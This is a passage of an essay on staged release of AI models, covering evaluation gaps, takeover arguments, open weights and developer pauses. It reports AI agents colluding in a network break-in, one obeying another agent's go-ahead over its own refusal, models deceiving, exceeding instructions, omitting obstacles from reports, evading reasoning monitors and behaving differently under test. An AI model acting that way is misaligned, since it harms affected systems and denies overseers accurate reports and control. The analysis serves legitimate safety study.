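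Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests with the same models facing similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large difference, and a false explanation shifted the results in the opposite direction from a true one. A tester therefore can't correct the results by a fixed amount, because the size and direction of the error depend on how the model interprets the test's purpose.

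One argument for staged release is that the early users are real people with real requests, so the model has no artificial setting to recognise. Williams and colleagues replayed old ChatGPT conversations partly for the same reason. A week with 1% of users is probably better evidence of a model's ordinary behaviour than most laboratory tests.

### Trials made while failure is survivable

Even a perfectly realistic trial differs from full use in one way, which is that people can still recover if it goes wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, make this difference central to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that building an AI far more capable than people would probably end in human extinction. Part of the argument concerns trials, and goes roughly as follows:

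1. Engineers make things reliable by watching them fail and correcting them.
2. This works on an AI only while people are able to correct it. An AI that was much more capable than people and had harmful aims could prevent them.
3. Everything engineers observe therefore comes from the period before an AI could win such a contest.
4. What they need to know is how it will behave afterwards, when they will not get a second attempt.

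A model that behaves well because it could not get away with behaving badly gives the same results in every early trial as a trustworthy model. A comment under the online essay *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* contrasts failures that people can learn from with a situation where "failure kills the observer". The commenter adds that a smooth transition between the two does not help, because engineers must still predict the second from the first.

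*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares the problem to launching a space probe, which no engineer can reach to fix. Software updates sent by radio help less than they seem to. In 1982, NASA sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars new software for charging its batteries. The update mistakenly overwrote data that the lander used to point its antenna at Earth, and NASA never heard from it again. Rolling back an AI model is also a remote repair, and it works as long as the provider controls the computers on which the model runs.

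Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, has given the best-known reply. A comment on *Irretrievability* quotes him as saying that Yudkowsky conflates the claim that people must succeed on the first critical attempt with the claim that they can learn nothing useful beforehand. Christiano rejects the second claim because he expects experiments and trial and error to teach researchers a lot. If progress is gradual, each model is only a little more capable than the last, so most dangerous tendencies should appear in a weaker form while people can still deal with them.

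The disagreement is about how much developers learn from early failures, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose developers build 100 models, each slightly more capable than the one before. People could recover from any failure of the first 80, but not from a serious failure of the last 20. Each model has a 1% chance of failing in a way that its predecessors gave no warning of. If developers learn nothing from the early failures, the chance of disaster in the last 20 is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. If they learn enough to cut the chance per model to 0.1%, the chance of disaster is about 2%.

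So small steps help only as far as the lessons from earlier models apply to later ones. Christiano expects them to apply well. Yudkowsky and Soares think the failures that matter most have causes that cannot become visible until an AI can act on them. If they are right, the 80 survivable models do little to reduce the 1%.

The Hugging Face incident partly supports each side. As Christiano would predict, the behaviour appeared early in a milder form, since cheating and forbidden messages had both increased during a training run that contributed to the model. OpenAI has since changed its training to discourage them, and calls the incident a "warning shot". But OpenAI staff saw the early signs in May and did not understand what they meant until July, which shows that people can fail to recognise the warnings that gradual change provides.

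Whether anyone will build an AI that people cannot correct is a separate question. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, treats its conclusion as unproven. The narrower point about trials seems right if such an AI is possible. A clean record at 1% or 50% of users shows how a model behaves while its provider can still switch it off, and no stage of a release can safely test how it behaves when the provider can't.

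### Harms that need a crowd

Some harms do not exist in a small trial. Software that sets petrol prices automatically became widely available in Germany in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred which stations used it from sudden changes in how they set prices. In places with two competing stations, profit margins did not rise when only one adopted the software. When both did, margins rose by about 28%, starting about a year later. The economists suspect that the programs had learned not to undercut each other.

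The usual way to test that software is to give it to a small random sample of stations. In a country with 10,000 towns that have two stations each, a 1% sample is 200 stations. In about 198 towns, one station gets the software and its rival does not, and nothing bad happens. On average, only one town has it at both stations, so the harm occurs only there and the developer will not notice it.

| Share of stations with the software | Towns where one station has it | Towns where both have it |
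|---|---|---|
| 1% | 198 | 1 |
| 10% | 1,800 | 100 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 100% | 0 | 10,000 |

The number of affected towns grows with the square of the share, so raising the share from 1% to 10% multiplies the harm by a hundred. By the time enough towns are affected for a developer to study, the software is in widespread use.

The developer could find the harm with the same 200 stations by choosing them differently. If it gave the software to both stations in 100 towns and to none in the other 9,900, the trial would contain 100 affected towns instead of one. The trial would also have to last more than a year, but any rise in petrol prices would be confined to those towns. This is much closer to what Taleb and colleagues mean by a local trial than a release to a random 1% of users. Random selection scatters the early users, so each meets almost only people without the product.

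Releasing a model one place at a time can contain only harms that stay local. Petrol stations compete with their neighbours, so a model's effects on their prices could stay local. Shares trade on a world market, and traders who all followed the same model would move that market together. A developer could give the model to a few trading firms and measure how they trade, but would still have to infer what a thousand firms would do.

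A small trial can sometimes detect an effect on public opinion that would do harm only at scale. Suppose a country with 30 million voters holds a referendum, and a new model moves one user in a hundred from Yes to No. If a trial gives the model to 1% of voters, 3,000 people change sides, which would hardly ever decide the result. If everyone has it, 300,000 change sides, which would reverse any Yes victory of fewer than 600,000 votes. Comparing the 300,000 users in the trial with 300,000 other voters would easily reveal the shift of one percentage point, provided the developer asked people how they meant to vote. The comparison becomes less reliable when users persuade their friends, because then people without the model change their minds too.

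Groups of AI agents are a harder case, because a group can do things that no member does alone. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents play a simple game. The program paired agents at random, asked each to pick a name from a list, and rewarded pairs that picked the same name. Each agent could see only its own last few rounds and was not told that it belonged to a group. The groups still settled on a shared name. They also favoured some names over others even when an agent tested alone showed no preference. A large enough committed minority could overturn a settled name. Choosing names is not dangerous, but the experiment shows that testing agents one at a time can miss what a group will do.

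The break-in at Hugging Face is a much more serious example. METR found that the agents reached results together that none could have reached alone, often because some of them ran experiments that risked failing their own task to get information for the rest. One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others. In a case that OpenAI describes, an agent reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and stopped. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and carried on. A tester who had run the first agent by itself might have recorded that it refused. (Some agents did leave, and wrote that the attack was unethical.)

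Developers can study crowds before release by running many agents together in a closed environment. The name game did this on a small scale, and OpenAI is now training its models to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. This would probably catch many problems, but the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of agents, from 45 pairs among ten agents to about 720,000 among 1,200. After release, agents from one company will also meet agents from others, with instructions that no single developer has seen. A staged release helps because the number of agents in contact also grows in stages, but only if someone monitors the interactions between agents as well as the agents themselves.

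### Copies that nobody can recall

With all the harms so far, the provider could at least withdraw the model. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, loses that ability. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose trained weights anyone may download and run. Examples include Meta's Llama models and the Chinese families Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM.

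Publishing a model's weights is the closest that AI comes to escaped seed. Anyone with a copy can make more, and each copy is as good as the original. Users can also train the model further on their own examples, and in doing so can remove the developer's safeguards. They can then publish the altered version, which others may alter again. A fault in the first model can therefore survive in later models with other names, as an engineered gene can turn up in a variety whose breeder never used it. The developer also cannot see what people do with their copies, so publication makes harm harder to measure as well as harder to undo.

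Unlike rape seed, which can survive in the soil and sprout unaided, a file of weights does nothing until somebody runs it, and the largest models need expensive computers. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand overwhelmed its computing capacity within three days, and the company stopped taking new subscribers. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, suggests this shortage as one reason to give the weights away, since other organisations could then run the model on their own machines. The spread of a large open model therefore depends on companies that authorities could identify, at least until computers become cheaper or somebody makes a smaller version.

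Developers can still stage an open release, and OpenAI did so in 2019. It announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, in February of that year, but held back the full version out of concern that people would use it for spam, impersonation and false news. It published progressively larger versions instead:

| Date | Size of the version published |
|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million parameters |
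| May 2019 | 355 million |
| August 2019 | 774 million |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion (the full model) |

Between steps, OpenAI worked with universities on how people might misuse the model and how to detect its writing. In a survey by Cornell researchers, readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the previous version's, so the last step added little credibility. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

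Unlike the provider of a hosted product, OpenAI could withhold the next stage but could not take back an earlier one. It could also delay access only until someone else built a similar model. In August two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI's staging lasted almost nine months, and for the last two or three months anyone could get a close substitute.

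Today's open releases move faster. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported on 23 October 2026 that Moonshot had begun offering the model as a hosted service that day and had promised the weights by 4 November. The company could have withdrawn a faulty model during those twelve days, but not after it published the weights on 4 November. Twelve days is enough to find a fault like the one in CrowdStrike's file, but not one that takes months to harm anybody.

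### How much time staging can buy

A company that keeps its weights private still has to reckon with those who publish theirs. If an open model with the same dangerous ability appears soon after, careful staging of the private one protects people only until then. Several estimates of this interval existed by the end of 2026:

| Estimate | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|
| Raschka, best open model on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
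| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8–10 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The first comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which finds the day a publicly available closed model first matched the score of the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on an index that combines many tests. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out, and it grew by a day every day after that because no better open model appeared. For other leading open models, the gap at release ranged from 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024 to 175 days for Amazon's Ergo, which came out on 1 December 2026 and scored lower than Kimi. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in the field, uses its own index. *How far behind are open models?* compares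 17 sets of test questions and finds a wider gap where the questions are secret, perhaps because developers can prepare their models for public questions.

Cybersecurity matters most for the previews described in the last section. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported the same gap in late October.

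Suppose a company finishes a model in January, and an open model with the same dangerous ability will come out in July. If the company spends four months on previews and stages, defenders get those four months to prepare, and the public gets the model in May. If it spends eight months, the open model comes out before the last stage, and the remaining stages no longer keep the ability from anyone. Holding back the closed model doesn't delay the open one, unless the open developers learn partly from the closed model's answers. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the time between finishing a model and an open model matching it may be longer than his figures suggest.

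Anthropic gave its Project Glasswing partners access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, judges that GLM-5.3 crossed the capability threshold that had made Mythos seem so dangerous. If so, the partners had a head start of about four months.

This limit applies much less to faults than to abilities. If a new version of ChatGPT flatters people or gives bad medical advice, OpenAI can stage the release for as long as it likes, because no other developer is on course to release that particular fault, though open models will have faults of their own. Staging is therefore more useful against the kind of harm GPT-4o caused than against the kind Glasswing addressed.

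### What has followed from open weights so far

Several people had warned in April that a model like Mythos in the wrong hands would be a disaster. About a month after GLM-5.3 came out, Lambert wrote that little seemed to have changed, and that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. October then brought a rush of critical flaws in widely used software and an uptick in reported break-ins, and people in the field named it "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert largely stood by his claim, but admitted that he was nervous, that he was not a security expert, and that "fine" understated what was coming for anyone who had not expected a period of turbulence.

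His reasons for calm are partly technical. Finding a flaw is only one of several steps in an attack, and defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first. He thinks open models balance the two sides. The evidence so far fits a costly scramble better than a catastrophe, but it covers only a few months. It also doesn't show how many of October's flaws people found with open models, so we can't tell from it whether releasing the weights made things worse.

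Open weights also have benefits that bear on the argument about local trials. A hospital or a small country can run a model without needing a foreign company's permission. Researchers can examine the model itself instead of sending it questions. Users who distrust a new version can keep the old one indefinitely, like the farmers who went on sowing their old seed, and no provider can change the model for everyone overnight. A copy on someone's own computer also keeps working when a hosted service fails for all its customers at once.

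Open weights could also reduce monoculture. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, counts only four substantial providers of closed models and many more developers of open ones, and organisations can adapt an open model to their own work. But most users choose from a few popular families, and versions adapted from the same model are likely to share many of its faults, which limits the variety. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies also share some of their errors. Still, a world with a dozen developers whose models anyone can run is less exposed to one company's bad update than a world with four closed providers, although nobody can withdraw an open model that turns out to be dangerous.

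## Is slow release a danger in itself, and who decides when to widen it?

OpenAI treats frequent release as a safety measure. Under its policy of iterative deployment, it releases each new model to the public and applies what it learns to the next one. *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI's statement of principles from early 2025, explains why. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does all mental work at least as well as a person, to arrive as a sudden leap. People could only prepare for a leap by practising, so it made sense to treat weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI says this is why it held back GPT-2 in 2019. It now expects the first AGI to be one in a series of steadily more useful systems. People can then learn from each system how to handle the next, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

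### The case for releasing early and often

Real use reveals faults that tests miss, and uses that nobody planned for. When OpenAI reviewed the GPT-4o update that flattered people, it listed among its biggest lessons that users had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which was less common a year earlier. Someone writing tests in 2024 would have had little reason to cover this. Developers who delay release until their tests are complete may be waiting for information they can get only by releasing.

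OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar lesson from a model trained to work on long tasks. During limited use inside the company, the model failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not covered, and the company paused access. It built new tests from those failures, added monitoring that follows a whole task, gave users more control, and then restored limited access. OpenAI concluded that the episode "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The episode does support that conclusion, but it equally supports starting with a small release, because a small group within the company found the faults.

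The second benefit is that society has time to adapt. A bank that has seen crude AI-written fraud can change its checks before convincing fraud arrives, and a school can rethink its homework while the models still make obvious mistakes. OpenAI considers the steady improvement of models an advantage for safety, because people encounter each improvement separately.

Holding models back therefore makes the next jump larger, though the company does not say so as bluntly. Suppose a developer improves its models by one step every two months. If it releases each one, the public adapts to six small steps a year, but if it keeps training and releases nothing for a year, the public gets all six steps at once. A rival or a thief may also determine when that happens.

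Delay also deprives people of benefits, as driverless taxis show. By Waymo's own comparison, its cars have prevented about 841 injury crashes. If caution had limited the company to half the distance and people had driven the rest, about 420 of those crashes would have happened. We can calculate this only in hindsight, because nobody knew the crash rate until the cars had driven the miles. Waymo has no such figure for freeways, so nobody can say whether California's ban of November 2026 has prevented injuries or caused them.

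Sometimes the delayed product is the safer one. OpenAI tested whether its models, when given a hard or impossible task, would go beyond the target they had permission to attack. In tests without the public product's safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. While OpenAI held Astra back, its customers were left with Sol. But OpenAI had built this test in response to the Hugging Face break-in, and a good score on a known failure is weaker evidence about unknown ones.

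### Who has to prove what

Miles Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, objected to the 2025 statement. He argued that it inclines the company to release a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). That would reverse the burden of proof in the 2014 paper.

Brundage also accused OpenAI of rewriting its history, and the staged release of GPT-2 gives him some support. That release looks more like a slow form of iterative deployment than like the old approach the company says it has left behind.

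OpenAI's policy does have exceptions. If a model's risks became unacceptable even relative to its benefits, the company says it might limit the model to trusted users or controlled settings, or release only tools the model made. It also concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the document was strong given its assumptions, but he strongly disagreed with several of them.

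### Paralysis and famine

Critics of precaution say that nothing is totally safe and that anyone who applied precaution consistently would never cross the road. Taleb and colleagues call this the paralysis fallacy. They reply that people do not cross blindfolded, and that a pedestrian who misjudges the traffic does not make anyone else step out, though others may even learn from the mistake. They call it "an inappropriate ego trip" to equate risks to one's own life with risks to civilisation.

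The comparison with pedestrians is weaker for a shared AI model, because its users' mistakes are not independent. When ChatGPT's default model has a fault, millions of people may act on the same kind of bad advice in the same week. That makes the harm widespread but not ruinous. The April 2025 update may have hurt some people badly, but it never endangered society as a whole. For harms like this, the 2014 paper recommends ordinary risk management, which takes the drawbacks of delay into account. It also warns that overreacting to a risk that is not systemic usually does more harm than good, like dangerous surgery to remove a benign growth. A developer could fairly quote that warning to defend a routine update.

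Advocates of modified crops also argued that without them people would starve. Taleb and colleagues compare this to urging people to play Russian roulette to get out of poverty. They blame hunger on bad economic and agricultural policy, and write that the United States was turning more than 40% of its corn into fuel, enough to feed two-thirds of a billion people. They answer the case for golden rice, which was engineered to relieve vitamin A deficiency, by pointing to older remedies such as adding vitamins to food.

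This is the weaker half of the reply, because an available remedy feeds nobody if governments don't adopt it. The fair comparison is between the new crop and whatever will probably happen without it. The same holds for driverless cars. Better roads and slower traffic would also prevent crashes, but a city that rejects the cars will not necessarily provide either.

The stronger half of the argument is that a new technology brings a limited gain while an error in it could be catastrophic, so it is a bad way to solve a problem that has simpler solutions. How much this asymmetry matters depends on the worst case. Suppose a release would save 1,000 lives a year. If the worst outcome is 100,000 deaths, with a chance of one in a thousand each year, the expected loss is 100 lives a year and the release is worth it. If the worst outcome is the death of all eight billion people, the release breaks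 even only when the yearly chance is about one in eight million, and no trial could measure a chance that small. The paper treats the harm as infinite, so on its terms no chance above zero is small enough to justify the release.

So the replies on paralysis and famine succeed if a release could cause ruin, and fail if its harm has a limit. Which is true depends on the model. Few people think a new conversational style for ChatGPT could end civilisation, but many more worry about agents that can break into computer networks, and about what their successors will be able to do.

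OpenAI's point about jumps complicates this because it makes delay a danger too. If withholding a model could also lead to ruin, both choices carry infinite harm and the paper's arithmetic doesn't show which is worse. Taleb and colleagues would probably reply that the jump is large only because the company kept building. They prefer removing a dangerous activity to managing it, and a developer that stops training as well as releasing doesn't build up a gap between its private models and its public ones. That works if the whole industry stops, but if only one company does, its rivals will still produce the jump.

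### Small in ability, small in reach

Both sides favour small steps and learning from real use, but they disagree about what makes a step small. OpenAI considers a step small if the new model is only a little more capable than the last, while Taleb and colleagues consider it small if the change affects only a little of the system before anyone knows whether it works.

| | Starts with few users | Starts with everyone |
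|---|---|---|
| Slightly more capable model | Both sides accept it | Iterative deployment accepts it; the ruin argument objects if the harm could be systemic |
| Much more capable model | OpenAI allows for this when risks are high; the ruin argument accepts it only if harm cannot leave the trial | Both sides object |

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, Sol, on 17 November 2026, according to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. Both appeared at the same time in ChatGPT Work, the coding tool Codex and the API, and subscribers from the $20 plan upwards could use them that day. On a test of long professional tasks, the new Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra, at less than a third of the cost. By that measure the gain in ability was modest, but a very large number of people got access at once.

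A modest change to a model can still introduce a serious fault. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update of April 2025 in advance because it expected the update to be fairly subtle. It later wrote that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", which comes close to conceding that a model's ability is a poor guide to how many people should get it first.

A developer could satisfy both sides by releasing small improvements and starting each with a small share of users. But long trials are hard to combine with frequent releases. OpenAI now replaces ChatGPT's default model every few months, and if a trial lasts longer than the gap between models, the developer must either cut it short or run several trials at once on separate groups of users.

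### Does a bad result stop an expansion?

In April 2025 OpenAI overrode its testers. In 2026 it stopped or slowed its most advanced models twice, both times before public release.

The August delay followed the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release, while its largest planned run stayed on hold. The company also extended its monitoring, which uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after setting stricter safety and security requirements, and launched GPT-6 Astra six days later. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the launch had slipped by "a certain number of weeks". Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as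 possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns.

The September decision went further. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and on 28 September it confirmed that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). People had expected a major improvement, especially in working without human help (Gangwar 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The company had launched two smaller models the week before.

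This is the clearest case so far of a bad result stopping a release, and OpenAI gave up a flagship product because of it. But it is evidence for testing inside the company, since no early group of users was involved. It does not show that OpenAI would halt a rollout already under way when users like the product, which was the situation in April 2025.

Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the safety results that OpenAI published with it. On most tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects test results to become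 more misleading as models improve, and so concludes that equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground.

Leaving out a known obstacle is similar to, but milder than, the deception that led OpenAI to reject GPT-6.1. OpenAI may still have applied the same standard to both models, since GPT-6.2 could have been far better than the model it replaced. Outsiders could judge this only if they had both models' scores and the limit OpenAI set in advance.

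An outside tester's findings led OpenAI to change the model before launch. SecureBio, which assesses whether AI could help someone misuse biology, received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes two layers of protection, the model's trained refusals and separate filters around it. With the filters off, an early variant rarely refused requests about evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every one. Versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the public would probably not have noticed the gap, but the trained refusals had nearly disappeared for these requests. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch.

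### Pausing while rivals carry on

A developer that stops alone gives its rivals time. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI announced its August pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's safety policy of April 2025 had already given it a way out of this conflict, stating that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out that line.

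Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause if its models' abilities outran its safeguards, whatever other companies did. It dropped its unilateral commitments in February 2026, reasoning that if careful developers stop while others go on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. That November, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" on the grounds that it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision.

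A promise to pause alone is hardest to keep when a rival is close behind, which is why a company would want to drop it. That difficulty also made the promise informative, because a company that will pause only if everyone else does has given up very little. Still, Anthropic is right that one company has limited power over the total.

Suppose four companies each release a model every twelve weeks, so that the public gets eight in 24 weeks. If one company doubles its interval, the public still gets seven. If that company instead keeps its pace and runs trials that remove 95% of the risk from each of its releases, the total risk falls by about 24%. The reduction is smaller if impatient customers move to a rival in the meantime. One company's careful stages protect its own users from its faults, but they barely slow the flow of new models to society.

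Only an agreement among developers, or a rule that binds them all, would do that. OpenAI says it will argue for compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop", even if capabilities then advance more slowly. This commits the company to making the argument, but not to stopping development.

### What the law requires

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires developers of general-purpose models to widen access in steps. The Code of Practice for the EU's AI Act, which developers may sign to show that they comply, gives gradually expanding access based on monitoring only as an example of a possible safeguard.

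California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act makes the largest developers publish their safety frameworks, report on new models when they release them, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. It sets no limit on how many people may receive a model on the first day. The federal executive order of June 2026 offers only voluntary review.

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how it meets the Californian and European rules. According to the document, the company still manages the most serious risks through its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, including where its practices go beyond the law. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, it was enforcing its own standard, which it could change.

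Public authorities have more power over a model after its release than before it. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model that carries systemic risk, and a US order forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline in June 2026. California could keep Waymo off its freeways because driverless cars need the state's permission to operate there. A chatbot needs no such permission, so the developer alone decides when to expand access from 1% of users to all of them.
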